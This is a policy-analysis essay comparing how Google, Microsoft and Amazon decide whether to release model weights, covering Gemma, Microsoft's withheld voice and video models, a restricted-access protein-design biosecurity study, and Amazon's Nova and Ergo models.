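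Google's original argument, that stronger open models already exist, still has some merit. On Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, Gemma 4 ranked 43rd in June 2026, behind several Chinese open-weight models. But the highest of those, GLM 5.1, has 744 billion weights and needs expensive hardware, while a compressed Gemma 4 needs about 19 gigabytes of memory. As Tse and colleagues argued, hardware limits who can misuse the largest models. Gemma's main attraction is that it performs almost as well as models many times its size, so comparing it with them understates what it adds.

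### What the Frontier Safety Framework says about open weights

Google published its first rules for dangerous models in May 2024. The April 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google takes precautions. For example, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed one of the alert thresholds that Google sets slightly below the critical levels.

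Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, Google must conclude that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level and that the model's weights are adequately protected. The recommended protection is meant to stop dishonest employees and well-resourced criminals, but not the most capable governments.

Google can also meet the second requirement by judging that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". It needs some exception of this kind to publish the weights of such a model, because it cannot both publish weights and guard them. But the framework gives no method for weighing benefits against risks, and leaves the decision to an unnamed "appropriate governance function" inside the company. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but criticises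 its thin section on governance and its limited accountability to outsiders.

The first requirement ought to be the harder one for an open model. When Google DeepMind (2025) published an earlier version of the framework, it acknowledged that people with access to a model's weights can remove most safeguards. However, Google may consider what other public models can do. If a competitor has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the framework treats the risk added by Google's model as probably low. Meta's 2025 rules had the same weakness.

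Meta's newer rules are stricter than Google's about testing before an open-weights release. Meta promises to fine-tune the model on dangerous subjects as part of that testing. Google promises to test with supporting software, extra computing and "other augmentations", which could include fine-tuning but don't have to.

It is also unclear how far the framework covers Gemma. It applies to frontier models, whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". Gemma is usually well below the best Gemini in capability, so Google could leave it out. Under the framework, Google may check whether a model below the frontier needs the full assessment, but it doesn't have to. In the reports on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, though, Google states that it upheld the framework's commitments.

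### From Google's own terms to Apache 2.0

Google's terms for the first three versions let developers build products on Gemma but prohibited a list of harmful uses. Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which Meta later chose for Muse Glimmer. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* notes that this gives developers full control over the models. Google's announcement of the change, *Gemma 4* (2026), reported more than 400 million downloads of Gemma models and over 100,000 variants made by other people.

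The new licence probably makes little difference to serious misuse, which Google had already admitted its terms could not stop. However, Google has given up a way to object when an identifiable company uses Gemma for something harmful but legal.

The change matters more to businesses, because they no longer have to wonder how Google might interpret its list of prohibited uses. Developers had long complained about Google's control over this, according to *Google launches truly open source Gemma 4*. Despite that headline, Gemma 4 doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's standard for open source, and Google itself calls the model open-weight in its technical report.

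Releasing Gemma poses little commercial risk to Google, because Gemini remains closed and a company that begins with Gemma may later pay for Gemini or Google's cloud. In its announcement, Google describes open technology as good for the company as well as its users. Competition probably influenced the licence too, since a developer who dislikes Google's terms can choose from several strong Chinese models.

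### A senator's complaint

Around the start of November 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had complained to Google's chief executive that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her and cited links that did not support it. She called this defamation, not a harmless mistake. Google replied that it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool for answering factual questions. Developers could still use the model through an API, and anyone could still download the weights.

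Meta had done much the same with Galactica in 2022, when it took down the demonstration but left the model available. Both companies removed the version that ordinary people were most likely to take for a source of facts. This remedy makes more sense for defamation than for hacking, because a false accusation does most of its damage when people read and believe it. An invented answer on a developer's laptop harms hardly anyone unless the developer publishes it.

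But removing Gemma from the AI Studio website did not correct the downloaded copies. It mainly made Google's own website less likely to publish such an answer, which reduced the company's legal and political risk. AI Studio later offered Gemma 4 on the day of its release, according to TBPN Digest's *Google releases Gemma 4 open models in four sizes under Apache license* (2026).

### An application form and a free download

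It is unclear which model is more dangerous. Gemma can help many people do fairly ordinary harm, such as writing fraudulent messages. AlphaFold 3 is useless for that, but it might help a few skilled people do something much worse. Requiring an academic affiliation is a poor defence against them, because anyone skilled enough to misuse AlphaFold 3 is quite likely to work at a university or government laboratory.

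Commercial value explains Google's choices better. AlphaFold 3 was the best model of its kind when it came out, and Isomorphic's business depended on it. Gemma is weaker than the models Google sells. Meta did something similar in 2026, when it released the weights of Muse Spark Open but withheld those of the stronger Muse Wonder.

An application form still has some value for safety. DeepMind knows who has received the weights, can turn down a suspicious applicant, and can warn everyone on the list if someone discovers a danger, none of which it can do for Gemma. But each approved scientist receives a complete copy, so the weights could still leak, as LLaMA's did after Meta gave them to approved researchers. DeepMind also judges the applications itself, whereas Microsoft gave that job to an outside body for its protein-design study. An outside body would have no reason to care whether an applicant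 competes with Isomorphic.

Google could use the same kind of form to share Gemini's weights. They would be more useful than Gemma's to scientists who study how the most capable models work, and vetting applicants would carry less risk than letting anyone download the weights. But a leak would cost Google much more, because it sells access to Gemini.

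## Microsoft's voice, video and language models: some never released, some withdrawn

In mid-April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia published a paper on VASA-1, which turns a photograph of a person into a video of that person talking, but refused to release the software. At about the same time, another team there released a language model, WizardLM-2, and deleted it within hours because the team had missed a required safety test. Microsoft never released VALL-E 2, a speech generator that copies voices. It released another speech generator, VibeVoice, in August 2025 but withdrew much of it ten days later.

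### Two papers without models

VALL-E 2 can read a text aloud in a new speaker's voice, given a few seconds of that person's recorded speech (Chen, Liu and colleagues, *VALL-E 2*, 2024). An existing audio-compression program turns speech into a series of codes, eight for each instant. One Transformer predicts the first code for each instant from the text and the voice sample, and a second predicts the other seven. Because the sample comes first in the series, the model continues in the same voice, much as a language model continues a text in the same style. The original VALL-E could get stuck in a loop, so VALL-E 2 changes how it picks the next code when recent ones repeat too often.

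The paper gives the formulas and names the public speech collection used for training. On two standard test sets, VALL-E 2 scored at least as well as real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and likeness to the speaker. Chen and colleagues call this human parity, but say the result holds only for those test sets and that a short or noisy sample makes the copy worse.

Microsoft withheld the trained model. Chen and colleagues warned that people could use it to fool voice-identification systems or impersonate someone. They said that using it on strangers' voices in the real world would require a procedure for confirming the speaker's consent and a model that detects synthetic speech. In July 2026, Microsoft still stated on the project's web page, *VALL-E Family*, that it had no plans for a product or wider access.

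*VASA-1* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes its method nearly as openly. The software separates a face's lasting features from its changing ones, such as head angle and eye and lip movements. A second program generates movements to match a speech recording, and the software applies them to the photograph. A desktop computer with one high-end graphics card can produce up to 40 frames a second after a delay of 170 milliseconds, fast enough for a live video call.

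Training took about ten days on a workstation with four graphics cards. The researchers used a public video collection of about 6,000 people and a private one of about 3,500. When they trained the movement program on only a tenth of their clips, the lips matched the speech about as well as with the full set, although the video quality fell. A good university group could therefore build something similar without Microsoft's private data.

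On the *VASA-1* project page, the team ruled out releasing a demo, an API, a product or "additional implementation details" until they were certain that people would use the technology responsibly and "in accordance with proper regulations". The Stack dates the statement to 15 April and notes that Meta had also held back a speech model until synthetic speech became easier to detect.

Microsoft could build both things that VALL-E 2's conditions require, and outsiders could check them. VASA-1's condition is closer to an indefinite refusal, because nobody can be certain how strangers will use a tool.

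Fear of impersonation convincingly explains both decisions. A company protecting its lead would be unlikely to publish its methods in such detail and would probably sell the results, but Microsoft kept both models from its own customers too. However, Microsoft didn't offer vetted researchers access in either statement, though they could have used the models to develop better detectors. The VASA-1 team said it was interested in detecting forgeries.

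### WizardLM-2: a missed test

Microsoft had a rule that should have stopped the release of WizardLM-2, but evidently a team could upload a model without following it. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) relays an employee's account that a Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication. The board tested whether a model would do harmful things, such as create violent or disturbing content. The team apologised on 16 April. In a post reproduced by Android Authority, it said it had not released a model for months and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing because it did not know the new process.

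Several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 before Microsoft deleted it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had also begun offering it. In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, OctoAI told customers they could still try the model. It also ran its own toxicity test, which Microsoft had not done.

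The risk was fairly low. WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, so after Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2, people could still use a model of the same size with much the same knowledge. The missing test also seems to have concerned offensive content more than weapons or hacking. But if Microsoft had made the same mistake with a more dangerous model, it could not have undone that release either.

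The team promised to finish the test quickly, but Microsoft does not seem to have restored the model. In July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face listed the company's model collections on the site, and none was for WizardLM.

### VibeVoice: a partial withdrawal

VibeVoice turns a script into a spoken conversation, such as a podcast, with up to four speakers and a length of up to 90 minutes. It can imitate a voice from a recording. The *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025) reports that listeners preferred it to leading open and closed systems. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025 and added a larger version the next day, according to the log on Microsoft's code page for the model, *VibeVoice* (2025).

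On 4 September Microsoft deleted the larger model, which has 7 billion weights, and all the code. An outside programmer recorded the deletion in a backup copy of the software, also called *VibeVoice* (2025). The next day Microsoft restored the page without the code, saying it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not say what they had done, but its documentation had warned of impersonation, fraud and disinformation, so these are the obvious candidates.

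The notice also said that the code would stay offline "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". A copy of the page from December still has that wording, though Microsoft had added a new model to the page by then (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft later shortened the notice to say only that it had removed the code. The old condition was unrealistic for software that people run on their own computers, but the shortened notice didn't say what would allow the code to return.

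The withdrawal did little to stop people from using VibeVoice. The backup's maker had copied the code about two days before Microsoft deleted it, and soon promised an unofficial program for fine-tuning. In August 2026 people could still download the larger model as *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, with instructions for running it.

Microsoft was also still hosting the smaller model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, which is hard to justify if voice cloning was the problem. Anyone could combine its weights with the backup code, so removing the original code inconvenienced amateurs for a day or so.

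Microsoft's next speech generator was more cautious. It released VibeVoice-Realtime, with half a billion weights, on 3 December 2025. The model card, Microsoft's *VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B*, describes the changes:

| Feature | VibeVoice, August 2025 | VibeVoice-Realtime, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | Up to four speakers, including voices from a user's recordings | One speaker at a time, from voices that Microsoft prepared |
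| Length | Up to 90 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Software that encodes a new voice | Included | Left out |

Anyone who wants a different voice has to ask Microsoft's team. The terms also exclude impersonation without the speaker's "explicit, recorded consent" and live deepfakes on phone or video calls. Like the August version, VibeVoice-Realtime adds an inaudible watermark and a spoken notice that AI made the audio. In January 2026 Microsoft added a VibeVoice speech recognition model, which cannot imitate anyone because its output is text.

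Leaving out the voice encoder is the most useful of these changes, because a user would have to replace it before giving the model a new voice. VibeVoice-Realtime also comes close to meeting the conditions for VALL-E 2. Its watermark helps with detection, and its prepared voices make a consent check for each user unnecessary, as long as Microsoft has the original speakers' permission. However, someone who wants to clone a voice can use the August model instead.

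### Whether withholding delayed anything

Microsoft could not have kept voice cloning from the public by withholding VALL-E 2, because other companies already offered it. The start-up ElevenLabs launched a public voice-cloning service in January 2023, and that autumn another start-up, Coqui, released XTTS, a downloadable model that could copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. Chen and colleagues' paper on VALL-E 2 lists many similar research systems, several of which built on the first VALL-E.

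At most, then, Microsoft delayed voice cloning as good as VALL-E 2's. The delay probably matters less for phone fraud than for faked recordings that people will study closely, because a poor phone connection hides a model's mistakes.

Microsoft itself ended much of that delay by releasing VibeVoice 14 months after the VALL-E 2 paper. It later compared VibeVoice-Realtime with VALL-E 2 on one of the test sets it had used to claim human parity for VALL-E 2. VibeVoice-Realtime got 2.0 per cent of words wrong, against 2.4 per cent for VALL-E 2, and scored 0.695 for likeness to the speaker, against 0.643. These are automatic scores on short sentences, and Microsoft must have used the voice encoder that it keeps from users. Still, they make it hard to reconcile withholding VALL-E 2 with releasing VibeVoice. If VALL-E 2 was too dangerous to release in 2024, Microsoft needed a good reason to release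 the first VibeVoice with its voice encoder a year later. Its watermark and spoken notice were not enough, because a user can cut the notice out of a recording and a victim on the phone cannot hear the watermark.

ETCentric's *Microsoft’s VASA-1 Can Generate Talking Faces in Real Time* names tools from Nvidia and Runway that could already do similar things when Microsoft announced VASA-1, though it cites a judgement that VASA-1 looked much more realistic. Seven months later, *JoyVASA* (2024), whose paper cites VASA-1, was also generating facial and head movements from speech. Nobody outside Microsoft can run VASA-1, so it is hard to say when a public tool first matched it. *VASA-3D* (2025) describes how Microsoft's researchers later used video from VASA-1 to train a system that makes a three-dimensional talking head from one picture.

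Withholding VASA-1 probably delayed misuse by some months, but withholding VALL-E 2 probably did little beyond keeping Microsoft from being associated with voice-cloning fraud. It also denied the model to people with aphasia or motor neurone disease, whom Chen and colleagues suggested it could help to speak. Microsoft could have served many of them through a closed product that checked the speaker's consent, without releasing any weights.

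### Phi and MAI

Microsoft now publishes the weights of many small models and offers its bigger ones as services. Its Hugging Face collections include several generations of Phi, a family of small language models, and MAI-DS-R1, its modified version of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) also lists Fara-7B, a small open-weight model that operates a computer for its user.

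The image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 are proprietary. Microsoft first tested MAI-Image-1 without filters and found that it could produce some harmful images, especially when people worded requests to evade its limits. Microsoft then added filters for requests and finished images, tested again, and made the filters stricter for images of children. For MAI-Image-2, staff also checked more than 2,000 generated images by hand. Microsoft had also removed violent and sexually abusive material from the training data, a protection that, unlike the filters, would remain if the weights were released.

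Microsoft first gave MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose language model, to selected customers, then tested it more widely and opened a public preview in August 2026.

In the year to June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. These figures suggest that checks like the one the WizardLM-2 team missed are now routine, but they do not show how often a review stops a release.

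### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft has a separate set of rules for its most advanced models. The first version, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, but does not yet set risk levels for either.

Microsoft starts with general tests of skills such as reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It runs them during and after training, before release, and at least every six months. A model that does well enough gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to draw out its dangerous abilities, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Microsoft then assigns the model a risk level for each danger, before counting any safeguards.

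| Level | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No answer, or only public information | Gathers public information but cannot usefully plan an attack |
| Medium | Some help for an expert with a known threat | Helps an unskilled person with simple spoofing, phishing or social engineering |
| High | Meaningful help for an expert with a new threat, or for a moderately skilled person with a known one | Meaningful help for a person of low to medium skill with highly disruptive attacks |
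| Critical | Meaningful help for an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or a much easier path for an unskilled person to a known one | Meaningful help for an unskilled person with major flaws, or new ways for well-resourced experts to attack hardened targets |

Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium risk with its usual safeguards. If a model is rated high or critical, Microsoft must reduce the risk to medium or lower before deploying it, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They must also have a case that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

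The framework has no separate rule for publishing weights. It mentions open-weight models only as part of the baseline Microsoft uses to judge how much a new model adds to existing dangers. But a high rating brings security requirements, including encrypted weights and tight limits on who can access them. Publishing the weights would break these requirements, so a strict reading rules out an open release of any model that was high-risk before safeguards. Google's framework, by contrast, has an explicit exception for open releases whose benefits outweigh the risks.

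These rules would not have restricted the models Microsoft withheld or withdrew in 2024 and 2025. VALL-E 2, VASA-1 and VibeVoice fall outside them because they are specialised models that would score nothing on tests of mathematics or software engineering. Even if Microsoft assessed them, help with impersonation seems closest to the "medium" level for cyberattacks, at which Microsoft may deploy a model. WizardLM-2, a fine-tuned model, would probably fall outside the rules as well. They cover such a model only if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computing used for the original, or more than about 3 × 10^24 operations when the original figure is unknown. Few fine-tuning projects come close to that.

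Microsoft covers such models only under its general AI rules, which may well suit them better. But it acknowledges in its transparency report that AI has made convincing fake voices easier to produce and that criminals use them for fraud. Microsoft could publish a threshold for voice cloning. The two conditions that Chen and colleagues wrote for VALL-E 2 would be a good start.

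## Microsoft's protein-design study: publishing a finding while restricting its details

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in the journal Science that AI tools could design variants of hazardous proteins that often escaped the checks at companies that make DNA to order. By then the team had helped to repair the checks. The paper leaves out the most sensitive data and code, but scientists can apply to an outside body for access. Microsoft had offered researchers no similar application process for its voice model VALL-E 2.

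### A private warning and a repair

A scientist who wants to make a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. The company checks the customer and runs the order through software that looks for toxins and parts of dangerous viruses. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether design tools that anyone could download might defeat the software. They started with the poison ricin. Horvitz recounts in a Microsoft Research podcast that two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested thousands of the designs and that their software missed them.

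Horvitz and Wittmann showed their results to a few trusted contacts, some in government. A biosecurity official at the White House called the finding the first "zero day" for AI and biosecurity. In software security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders don't yet know about and so have had no time to fix. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz then asked the company's security chief how to handle such a flaw. On the chief's advice, the team organised itself like a computer emergency response team, a small group that works on a fix in confidence.

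Jacob Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, asked his colleagues whom they could safely tell. They decided that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well join them, since there was no point in keeping such people out.

Makers of the main screening programs had a first fix within a week or two, according to Wittmann. A fix for ricin might have worked only for ricin, so the team widened the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 from viruses) and about 76,000 designs. In July 2024, after about ten months of confidential work, the team described the flaw to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with more than 40 members in ten countries, and told it where to get the updated software. The flaw became public that December, in a preliminary paper that left out many details.

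The updated software caught most of the designs, though press reports give different figures. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that about 3 per cent still got through. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* gives an average detection rate of 72 per cent, with nearly all of the most hazardous designs caught. The most likely explanation is that the 3 per cent covers only the designs with the best chance of working like the original protein. The team most wanted to catch those, because a design that doesn't work is harmless even if the software misses it.

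Nobody knows how many of the designed proteins would have worked. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, noted that the team had not made any of them, and that international treaties on biological weapons might forbid doing so, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). A later laboratory study used harmless proteins instead. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study as showing that the design tools may not yet be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the updated software. The original danger may therefore have been smaller than the headlines suggested.

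### Eighteen months on what to publish

The team wrote its first paper within a month and extended it within two. Wittmann said the team then spent 18 months to two years working out what the paper should contain and how to release it.

Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave conflicting advice. Tessa Alexanian, one of the study's authors, is the technical lead at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. She recalled that some of those consulted thought nobody should ever share such information, because an engineered virus could kill so many people. Others said that nobody could build defences without the information.

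The team initially withheld details as a precaution, and Science objected. The Tech (2025) reports that the journal rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work. Horvitz gives a milder account, in which the reviewers wanted some of the withheld details. He wasn't surprised, since replication by the wrong people was "the exact same thing we're trying to avoid". Nature had faced a similar choice over AlphaFold 3 and had published without the code. Science resisted for longer, and the authors devised a way for other scientists to get the details.

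An older way of handling such results was to withhold the details entirely. A few years earlier, another team had used AI to design 40,000 molecules with properties like those of nerve agents, and had left the structures out of its paper. This approach is easy and fairly safe, but it gives other scientists no regular way to check the work or use it to build defences.

Alexanian said that for each piece of information, the authors asked what they feared someone would do with it and whether publishing it would change the risk at all. Meta and Google apply the same marginal-risk test to models. Much of what the preliminary paper had left out turned out to add little risk, so the final paper included it. Scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design told Alexanian that they found even the preliminary paper more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology,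 which contained hardly any data. Secrecy can therefore harm safety too, if it stops people from believing a warning.

### The tiers, the committee and the endowment

The authors sorted what remained into three tiers, according to how much work each would save someone who meant harm.

| Material | What it might save a malicious person | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|
| The published paper | Little, in the authors' judgement | Anyone |
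| The designed sequences | Setting up the design tools and running them | Approved applicants |
| The sequences with the screening results | The same work, plus testing the designs | Approved applicants |
| The code | Assembling the whole system from public parts | Approved applicants |

An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, a committee of biosecurity experts then checks that the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, in which they promise not to disclose it.

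IBBIS modelled the vetting on how DNA companies check their customers, and intends most applicants to pass. Alexanian said applicants need a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, and a reason for wanting the data. IBBIS gives its reasons to anyone it refuses and invites a reply. Unlike DeepMind's conditions for the AlphaFold 3 weights, these rules don't exclude companies, which matters because many of the people who write screening software work for businesses.

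Microsoft pays for this through an endowment to IBBIS, but didn't say in its announcement how large the endowment is. It copied the idea from a Stanford project meant to study AI for a hundred years. An endowment should make IBBIS more independent than an annual grant would, because Microsoft cannot threaten to stop paying if it dislikes a decision. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over the material.

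The arrangement also provides for declassification "when risks subside", though Microsoft doesn't say who would decide this or how. The risk from the restricted files could fall in two ways. Screening might improve until it caught all the designs, making them harmless to publish. Or public design tools might become so easy to use that the files no longer saved anyone much work, in which case secrecy would no longer help even though the danger had grown.

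Fear of misuse explains these choices much better than commercial interest. Microsoft doesn't make DNA to order, it let a third party decide who gets access, and it made declassification depend on the risk. Microsoft gained a good deal of favourable publicity, but it could have had most of that without paying for an endowment.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The team took its procedure from coordinated disclosure, a software security practice in which researchers privately tell a program's maker about a flaw and publish it after the maker releases a patch. Researchers can usually publish all the details by then, because they are of little use against anyone who has installed the patch. Horvitz imagined biosecurity software that updates itself in the background, as Windows does.

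His team followed this procedure until the last step, but it went on withholding details after the repair, with no fixed end date.

Microsoft had good reason to restrict the details, because the patch was only partial. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the industry consortium, said new tools had no fixed set of threats to detect, since people could apply the same design methods to any harmful protein. eWeek also notes that some DNA companies don't screen orders at all, so updating the screening software can't catch dangerous orders placed with them. The study met only the first of Shevlane and Dafoe's three conditions for publishing flaws safely. The patch came quickly, but it was incomplete and did not reach everyone.

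Screening flaws also tend to affect many products at once. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) traces these flaws to changes in biological knowledge and to problems in the public databases that the products share. A researcher who finds a flaw therefore has to warn a whole industry, including direct competitors, and a leak before the flaw is fixed could expose every affected product.

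Biology is easier to defend in one respect. Alexanian pointed out that a design on a computer can't hurt anybody until someone makes the protein or virus, so there is a physical step at which to stop them. Attempts also seem very rare. In ten years Twist has referred fewer than five orders to the police or other authorities, and Diggans thinks the number of people trying to misuse the technology may be close to zero. That count of referrals is reassuring about clumsy attempts, but it can't include an order that nobody found suspicious.

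### Objections to the arrangement

The most obvious worry is that a committee will favour people like its own members. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, which discusses a similar programme at OpenAI, warns that a narrow idea of who can be trusted would reproduce existing privilege through government contacts and institutional prestige. It argues that access should depend on a person's role, competence and accountability, and should include scientists in the regions most likely to suffer from outbreaks. IBBIS partly addresses this worry by giving reasons for its refusals. But someone must still decide which institutions are "recognisable", and Alexanian mentions no appeal to anyone outside IBBIS.

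Vetting also takes time. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about a broader proposal to sort biological data into levels by hazard. In the first weeks of a pandemic, when laboratories everywhere need data on a new virus, even a short wait for access could lead to more deaths. Delay matters much less for the screening study, because the software makers had what they needed long before the paper came out. It mostly affects scientists outside the original group who want to build a better screening method.

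The arrangement depends heavily on IBBIS, which is young for an organization with a permanent responsibility. It began work in 2024 and makes its own free screening software, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. There is a plan for a successor if it closes, but the plan doesn't address the more awkward problem that IBBIS has a stake in the study. Alexanian, who works there, is a co-author, so a scientist who suspects a mistake has to ask a co-author's employer for the evidence, and the non-disclosure terms may stop them from showing readers any mistake they find. There is no sign that IBBIS has abused this position, but having a few committee members with no connection to the study and publishing a record of decisions would make it easier to trust.

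Diggans and Wittmann concede that the repair is incomplete. Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months, since the design tools it used were already two years old when the paper appeared. Wittmann wants several layers of defence, so that DNA screening is not the only obstacle. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, told reporters that design tools should have protections built in. Wittmann prefers to put most safeguards elsewhere in the system, because a tool that designs useful proteins can design harmful ones in the same way and cannot easily distinguish between the two. His case is stronger for tools that people have already downloaded, but Yassif's proposal could still help with new ones that run on their makers' servers.

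So far the repair has held up fairly well. In July 2026 Wittmann and colleagues published a harder test of four updated screening products. Two detected the hazardous material reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones. The researchers still expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and say none of the replacements under development is ready for use.

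### The arrangement in 2026

The same follow-up study is the clearest evidence that the arrangement is still in use. The researchers kept their supplementary data out of the public paper and again directed applicants to IBBIS. Most of them had also worked on the first study, so their choice is weak evidence that other scientists find the procedure acceptable.

They give no figures for how many people have applied for restricted material, how many IBBIS has approved or how long applicants waited. IBBIS could publish these figures without revealing anything dangerous, and doing so would address complaints about gatekeeping and delay better than describing the rules can. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the vetting is generous and quick, as Alexanian intended, or whether hardly anyone has tried it.

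Repairing flaws together before publication has become more common. Alexanian and colleagues report that the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which maintains a shared definition of dangerous sequences, has since coordinated a response to a possible flaw studied by a different group. The consortium has drawn up data-sharing agreements based on those used in computer security and is setting up a permanent working group. Manifund's *Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium* puts its membership at more than 30 organisations. The next team to find a flaw should therefore know whom to contact, which Horvitz and Wittmann had to work out for themselves.

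Several organisations now restrict access to biological AI in similar ways, although it isn't clear that any of them took the idea from Microsoft. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (January 2026) proposed tiers of access based on each tool's risk, with guidance on checking users' identities. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to its own research platform, partly for biosecurity and partly to protect patients' records and commercial data. OpenAI offers a biodefence programme to selected developers and governments. Scientists who want to work with restricted terms or sequences on Biohub's platform can apply through a short form, *Request for Research Access*, and approval may take up to 30 days.

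These schemes mostly govern the use of a tool, whose owner can monitor users and cut them off. IBBIS instead hands over files, and once an approved scientist has a copy, IBBIS has to rely on a signed agreement, much as Meta did when it sent the first LLaMA weights to researchers. A leak is probably less likely here, because far fewer people want hazardous protein designs than wanted a free language model.

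Science could make demands of Horvitz's team because the team wanted to publish there. Other journals could adopt the same arrangement, but it would affect only people who want to publish in them. At a US National Academies workshop, one speaker said that many developers of biological AI tools "don't care about publications" and put their models straight onto their own websites.

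## Amazon: closed Nova models, published research and a cloud that hosts other companies' weights

Amazon makes money when other companies run AI models on its computers, whoever built the models. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out the computers and runs Bedrock, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models through a single API. Amazon's own main language models, the Nova family, have stayed closed. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released the weights of a new model, Ergo.

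### What Amazon gives away and what it keeps

Amazon's researchers publish papers and code under the name Amazon Science. They also release Chronos, a family of downloadable models that forecast series of numbers, such as sales or electricity demand. The original Chronos models rescale each series, sort its values into a fixed set of bins and predict the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. They are small, with at most 710 million weights, and come under the Apache 2.0 licence. Such forecasts seem unlikely to help with a serious attack, so Amazon had little reason to withhold the models. AWS also releases Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. It works with Llama and other companies' models as well as those on Bedrock.

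Amazon publishes technical reports about its Nova models but not their weights. People can use the models through Bedrock or try them on a public website (Amazon, 2026). *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Bedrock had more than 100 open-weight models before Ergo, none of which Amazon had built from scratch. None of them, therefore, was a Nova model.

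Amazon's closest equivalent to an open Nova model is Nova Forge, a service it launched in December 2025 and calls "open training" (Amazon, 2025). Amazon argues that fine-tuning a finished model changes it only superficially, and that continuing to train an open-weight model without its original data may damage basic skills such as following instructions. Forge customers start from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after the early, middle and final stages of training, and continue training on a mix of their own data and data that Amazon has selected. For example, a drug company could add its laboratory records at an early stage, when the model is still learning general facts about the world.

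This access is for paying customers, so "open" means something different here than in "open-weight". It also creates a safety problem, because developers mostly train a model to refuse harmful requests in the final stage. A customer who starts from an early checkpoint may therefore have a model that never learned to refuse, and Amazon then has to rely on knowing its customers and on filters around the model.

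### Ergo

In July 2026 Amazon began winding down most of the Nova line, including its high-end Premier model and its image and video generators. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reports that Amazon moved the resources to a new group, Frontier Model Research, under Pieter Abbeel. That group built Ergo, mainly for programming and office work. The model has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them at a time.

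Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solved 65 per cent of a private set of software engineering tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 59 per cent, and the closed Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85 per cent. However, *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Ergo scores 38 points on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, against Kimi's 47. Since people could already download a model about as good or better, Ergo's marginal risk is probably modest.

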